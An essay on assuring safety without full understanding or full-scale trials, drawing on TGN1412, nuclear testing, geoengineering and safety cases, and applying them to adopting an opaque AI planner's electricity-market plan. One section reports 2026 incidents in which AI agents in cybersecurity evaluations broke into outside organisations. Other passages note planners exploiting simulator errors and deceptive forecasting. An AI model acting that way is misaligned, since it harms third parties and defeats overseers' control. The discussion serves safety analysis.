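TGN1412 was an antibody that a German company, TeGenero, hoped would treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. It attached to CD28, a protein on the immune system's T cells. A T cell normally needs two signals to become active, one from the receptor that recognises a germ and one from CD28. TGN1412 activated the cells through CD28 alone. In rats this mainly multiplied the T cells that calm the immune system.

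On 13 March 2006, six healthy men in London became the first people to receive the antibody TGN1412, and two others received a placebo. The dose was 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Monkeys had tolerated 500 times as much, 50 milligrams per kilogram, every week for four weeks. Within about 90 minutes the six men had headaches, pain and fever, and their blood pressure fell. Their T cells had released large amounts of signalling chemicals, and within a day all six were in intensive care with failing organs. All survived, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

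TeGenero tested the antibody in monkeys because the part of CD28 it attaches to is identical in monkeys and people. But researchers later found that one kind of T cell, which remembers past infections and releases these chemicals quickly, carries CD28 in people but not in those monkeys. The antibody had nothing to attach to on those cells in the monkeys, so no dose could have revealed the danger.

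Some of the knowledge needed to predict the harm already existed. At concentration $C$, an antibody occupies roughly this share of the proteins it attaches to:

$$\frac{C}{C+K_d}$$

where $K_d$ is the concentration at which it occupies half of them. For TGN1412 that was about 1.9 nanomolar. A dose of 0.1 milligrams per kilogram gives about 18.7 nanomolar in the blood, so the men's first dose occupied about 91% of their CD28. Occupying only 10% would have taken a dose about 90 times smaller. An expert group set up by the British government made this calculation after the accident, and regulators now want companies to choose the first dose of a risky drug from the smallest amount expected to have any effect, as well as from what animals tolerate.

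The clinic also gave the six men the drug about ten minutes apart. If it had waited a day after the first, one man would have fallen ill instead of six. Researchers later tried the antibody again, starting at a thousandth of the London dose, and saw no such reaction.

TGN1412 shows that knowing a drug's mechanism does not guarantee its safety. TeGenero understood how the antibody worked on CD28 but missed a difference between species that nobody had thought to look for. The difference became clear within hours in a human trial, and a much smaller dose would have revealed it with far less harm.

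### Nuclear weapons without explosions

Physicists had to rule out a much larger harm by calculation alone. In 1942 Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb could make nitrogen in the air fuse, releasing enough heat to ignite the surrounding air and burn the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe calculated that it couldn't, and the first bomb exploded in July 1945. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller gave a fuller account only in August 1946, in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*.

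A fire in the air could spread only if fusion produced energy faster than the hot gas lost it as radiation. Konopinski and his colleagues didn't know exactly how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed a rate near the highest that seemed physically possible. Even at that rate, the losses exceeded the energy produced at every temperature. A fire would also have had to start in a region far bigger than any bomb of the time could heat. They found a runaway reaction unlikely but still called further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

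They wanted only a limit, which required less knowledge than a full prediction. They had to be sure that the gains were no higher than one figure and the losses no lower than another. People may sometimes be able to do the same for an AI plan they can't follow. Officials who don't know why a planner wants to rearrange a reservoir's gates may still be able to show that no arrangement could release enough water to flood the town.

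The weak point is the chance of a mistake in the argument itself. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg write the probability of a disaster $X$, given an argument $A$ that it won't happen, as

$$P(X)=P(X\mid A)\,P(A)+P(X\mid \text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A)$$

where $A$ means that the argument is sound. Suppose a calculation gives odds of one in a billion, but one such calculation in 1,000 contains a serious error, and when there is an error the chance of disaster is one in 1,000. The total is then about one in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possible error.

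Weapons scientists made such an error in 1954, when they expected Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific, to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because one form of lithium in the bomb, which they had assumed would play almost no part in the reaction, contributed heavily. Fallout sickened people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one crew member died.

The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests, the last of them in September 1992. Since then its laboratories have had to judge every year whether ageing weapons would still work, without exploding any. They take some apart to look for decay, squeeze plutonium with explosives without letting a chain reaction sustain itself, and run computer models that they have checked against the old tests. For each critical stage they compare the margin $M$, by which the weapon should exceed the minimum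 it needs, with the uncertainty $U$ in their estimates. Suppose a weapon's first stage must release 5 units of energy to set off the second, the models predict 8, and they could be wrong by 1.5. Then

$$\frac{M}{U}=\frac{8-5}{1.5}=2,$$

and the laboratories can accept it. If the ratio falls towards 1, they have to repair the weapon or reduce the uncertainty.

This works because the weapons have hardly changed and there is a record of a thousand tests to compare them with. In the 2000s, engineers refurbishing the W76 warhead needed to make more of a secret material code-named Fogbank, last produced in the 1980s. They rebuilt the process, but the new batches weren't right. According to an account in Los Alamos's *Nuclear Weapons Journal* (2009), the original ingredients had contained an essential impurity, which the modern process removed. The people who first made Fogbank had not known that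 the impurity mattered. People could safely rely on Fogbank without understanding it as long as nobody altered it. A country that adopted an unexplained AI plan would face the same difficulty when it came to revise the plan.

### Testing a way to cool the planet

In solar geoengineering, aircraft would spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the Earth. The basic mechanism is well known. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo put millions of tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere and cooled the planet by about half a degree for a year or two. People disagree about the side effects, especially on rainfall, and about whether a test could reveal them.

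Alan Robock and colleagues argued in *A Test for Geoengineering?* (2010) that nobody can test how spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere would affect the climate without doing it at full scale. One reason is that small releases don't show how a constantly replenished cloud would behave. New droplets would stick to old ones and form larger particles, which reflect less light and fall sooner. The 1991 eruption of Pinatubo doesn't show this either, because it added particles only once.

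The other reason is the weather. Suppose global temperature varies from year to year by about $\sigma=0.1$ °C for unrelated reasons, and scientists compare $n$ years of spraying with $n$ years before it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a cooling of $\Delta$, they need

$$n\approx 2\left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

years. A full-scale cooling of 0.5 °C would show up within about a year. A test a tenth of that size would take about 63 years of spraying, because dividing the effect by ten multiplies the time by a hundred. Changes in one region's rainfall are harder still to detect.

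Douglas MacMynowski, David Keith and colleagues were more hopeful in *Can We Test Geoengineering?* (2011), concluding that a test well below full scale could measure some of the climate's response if it ran for a decade or more. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since a decade of spraying on that scale is already a kind of deployment. The spraying could also be hard to stop. If it had been offsetting a degree of warming, most of that warming would return within a decade or two of stopping, faster than many ecosystems and farmers could adapt.

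Even small experiments have run into opposition. Harvard researchers planned to release a couple of kilograms of particles from a balloon to study how they mix. In 2021 they called off a first flight in Sweden, which would have released no particles, after the Saami Council and environmental groups objected. The university ended the project in 2024. The experiment could have taught scientists about the particles but not about the monsoon.

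### Tests that do the harm themselves

The worst nuclear accident in history, at Chernobyl in April 1986, happened during a safety test. Engineers wanted to know whether a turbine that was slowing down could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators took over. The question was sensible, but they switched off several safety systems to run the test and did not know that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the reactor's power.

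Tests of AI systems have now harmed outsiders too. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. Testers had thought the agents were isolated from one another. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

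Yudkowsky warned in 2022 that testing a powerful planner could itself be dangerous, and these break-ins make that warning less speculative. They were survivable, and the companies learned from them. But testing an agent safely depends on knowing what it can reach, and in these cases the testers were wrong about that.

### Simulations and pilots

Suppose an AI planner recommends a new electricity market for reasons no economist can follow. This case presents most of these difficulties at once. The people deciding whether to adopt the plan have several possible substitutes for a trial, and each requires understanding something, though not always the plan.

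The designers of a market could simulate it, but they would have to understand it well enough to build the model, including how traders would exploit the rules. California opened a redesigned electricity market in 1998, and by December 2000 wholesale prices were roughly ten times what they had been a year earlier. Companies had held back power and exploited loopholes in the rules. Two economists, Severin Borenstein and James Bushnell, had simulated the market beforehand and found that large producers could profitably raise prices when demand was high. They found this because they knew that a company with enough of the supply gains by selling less and built that into their model, whereas a model with honest traders would have predicted low prices.

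If developers let an AI planner search for plans that score well in the simulator, the search favours plans that benefit from the simulator's mistakes, as with the detector designs. Officials should at least score the plan on a second simulator that other people built and the planner has never used.

Planners could also try the plan in one town, but to learn from the result they have to understand what changes with size. A town buys too little electricity to affect the price of gas, and traders have little reason to spend months looking for loopholes in its rules. Bruno Crépon and colleagues measured one effect of size in a French programme that helped young graduates find work. They varied the share of jobseekers who got help across 235 areas, from none to all. Some of the gains came at the expense of jobseekers who got no help, and an ordinary trial comparing the two groups in the same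 town would have counted their losses as a benefit of the programme. The design worked because somebody suspected beforehand that people were competing for the same jobs.

### Stages and separate steps

Introducing a plan gradually, with the option of going back, needs the least understanding of the plan itself. People have to know what sign of trouble to watch for, how long it takes to appear, and whether they can really undo what they have done. The delay is easy to underestimate. If a plan reaches $N_0$ people at first, the number doubles every $T$ months, and harm takes $L$ months to show, then by the time the first people show harm the plan has reached

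$$N_0\times 2^{L/T}$$

people. Starting with 1,000 people and doubling every month, a harm that takes a year to appear will have time to reach about 4 million. If the number doubles once a year, it will reach 2,000. A cautious schedule has to be slow compared with the slowest harm that matters, so officials need some idea of what that harm is. DES would have defeated any schedule that didn't allow for the patients' daughters.

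Some plans can't start small. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right, early one morning in September 1967, all traffic had to change at once. In an electricity market, officials could raise the share of power sold under new rules a little each year, but they couldn't easily reverse the change once companies had closed power stations because of it.

When a plan is too risky to try whole, people may still be able to try parts of it. NASA tested its lunar lander in Earth orbit on Apollo 9 and flew it to within about 15 kilometres of the Moon's surface on Apollo 10, so only the last stretch was new for Apollo 11. During that stretch, the lander's computer raised alarms because a radar not needed for landing was using up the computer's processing time. Engineers in Houston had studied such alarms after a rehearsal a few weeks before and knew that the computer would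 drop less important tasks, so they told the crew to carry on.

People can split a plan this way only if they know how the parts affect each other. In Texas in February 2021, electricity companies cut power to some of the equipment that supplied gas to power stations, which made the electricity shortage worse. Testing the gas system or the electricity system alone would not have shown this problem.

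They also need to be able to tell whether each step worked. They can do this without understanding the plan if the planner says in advance what people should observe after each step, such as the average price in the first winter. If a planner with no real grasp of the market had a one-in-five chance of getting each forecast right, it would get five in a row right about once in 3,000 tries. Five correct forecasts would therefore be good evidence that the planner understands the market, but no evidence that it wants what the officials want, because a planner with bad goals could also make every early forecast come true.

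### Proof against a model of the world

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose applying something like machine-checked mathematics to the physical world. A world model describes how an AI system's actions affect everything relevant, a specification states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system's output meets the specification in that model, or at least calculates an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. People would need to understand the world model and the specification, and both would have to be right, but they wouldn't need to understand the plan or trust the planner.

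How realistic such a proof is depends on the subject. Engineers know the equations for power flowing through a grid, so it seems achievable to prove that a new switching scheme never overloads a line as long as demand and weather stay within set limits. They have no such equations for how traders behave. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to help write the models, but people would then have to check a model that may be too large to read. Critics such as Andrew Dickson doubt that anyone can build good enough models of systems like the human body or gather the measurements the proofs would need.

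A proof about software is limited by the model it relies on. In 2009 Australian researchers proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves exactly as its specification says. The proof was far longer than the program, but it assumed that the hardware worked as described and didn't cover secrets that leak through timing. In 2018 researchers published Spectre, a family of attacks that use timing to extract secrets from ordinary processors. The theorem is still true and rules out many kinds of bug, but anyone relying on it needs to know what it doesn't cover.

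### Safety cases

The last substitute, a safety case, can include all the others. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began requiring offshore operators to explain in writing why each platform was safe enough. They have to name the hazards, say what controls them, and give evidence that the controls work.

*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) divides the possible arguments that an AI system is safe into four kinds. Developers could show that the system is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, or that it can be trusted to behave well although it could do harm, or they could rely on the judgement of other AI systems that have earned trust. The first two arguments don't require understanding how the system thinks, but they do require a good knowledge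 of what it can do, which is hard to get, as the 2026 break-ins show. The third requires either examining how the system works internally or using tests that it can't recognise as tests.

Reviewers have to understand the argument and be willing to reject it. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard, the year after its safety case was finished. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork. They left many hazards unexamined and missed the one that probably caused the fire.

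A safety case for the opaque electricity plan would have the same weakness if its writers already wanted the plan. The most convincing case would rest mostly on safeguards, with little about why the plan should succeed. The old market's rules would stay in force as a fallback, no power station would close during the first five years, and a named official could halt the change when prices passed a stated level. Engineers and economists could check each safeguard without understanding the planner's reasons, but the case would cover only the harms its writers had thought to include.
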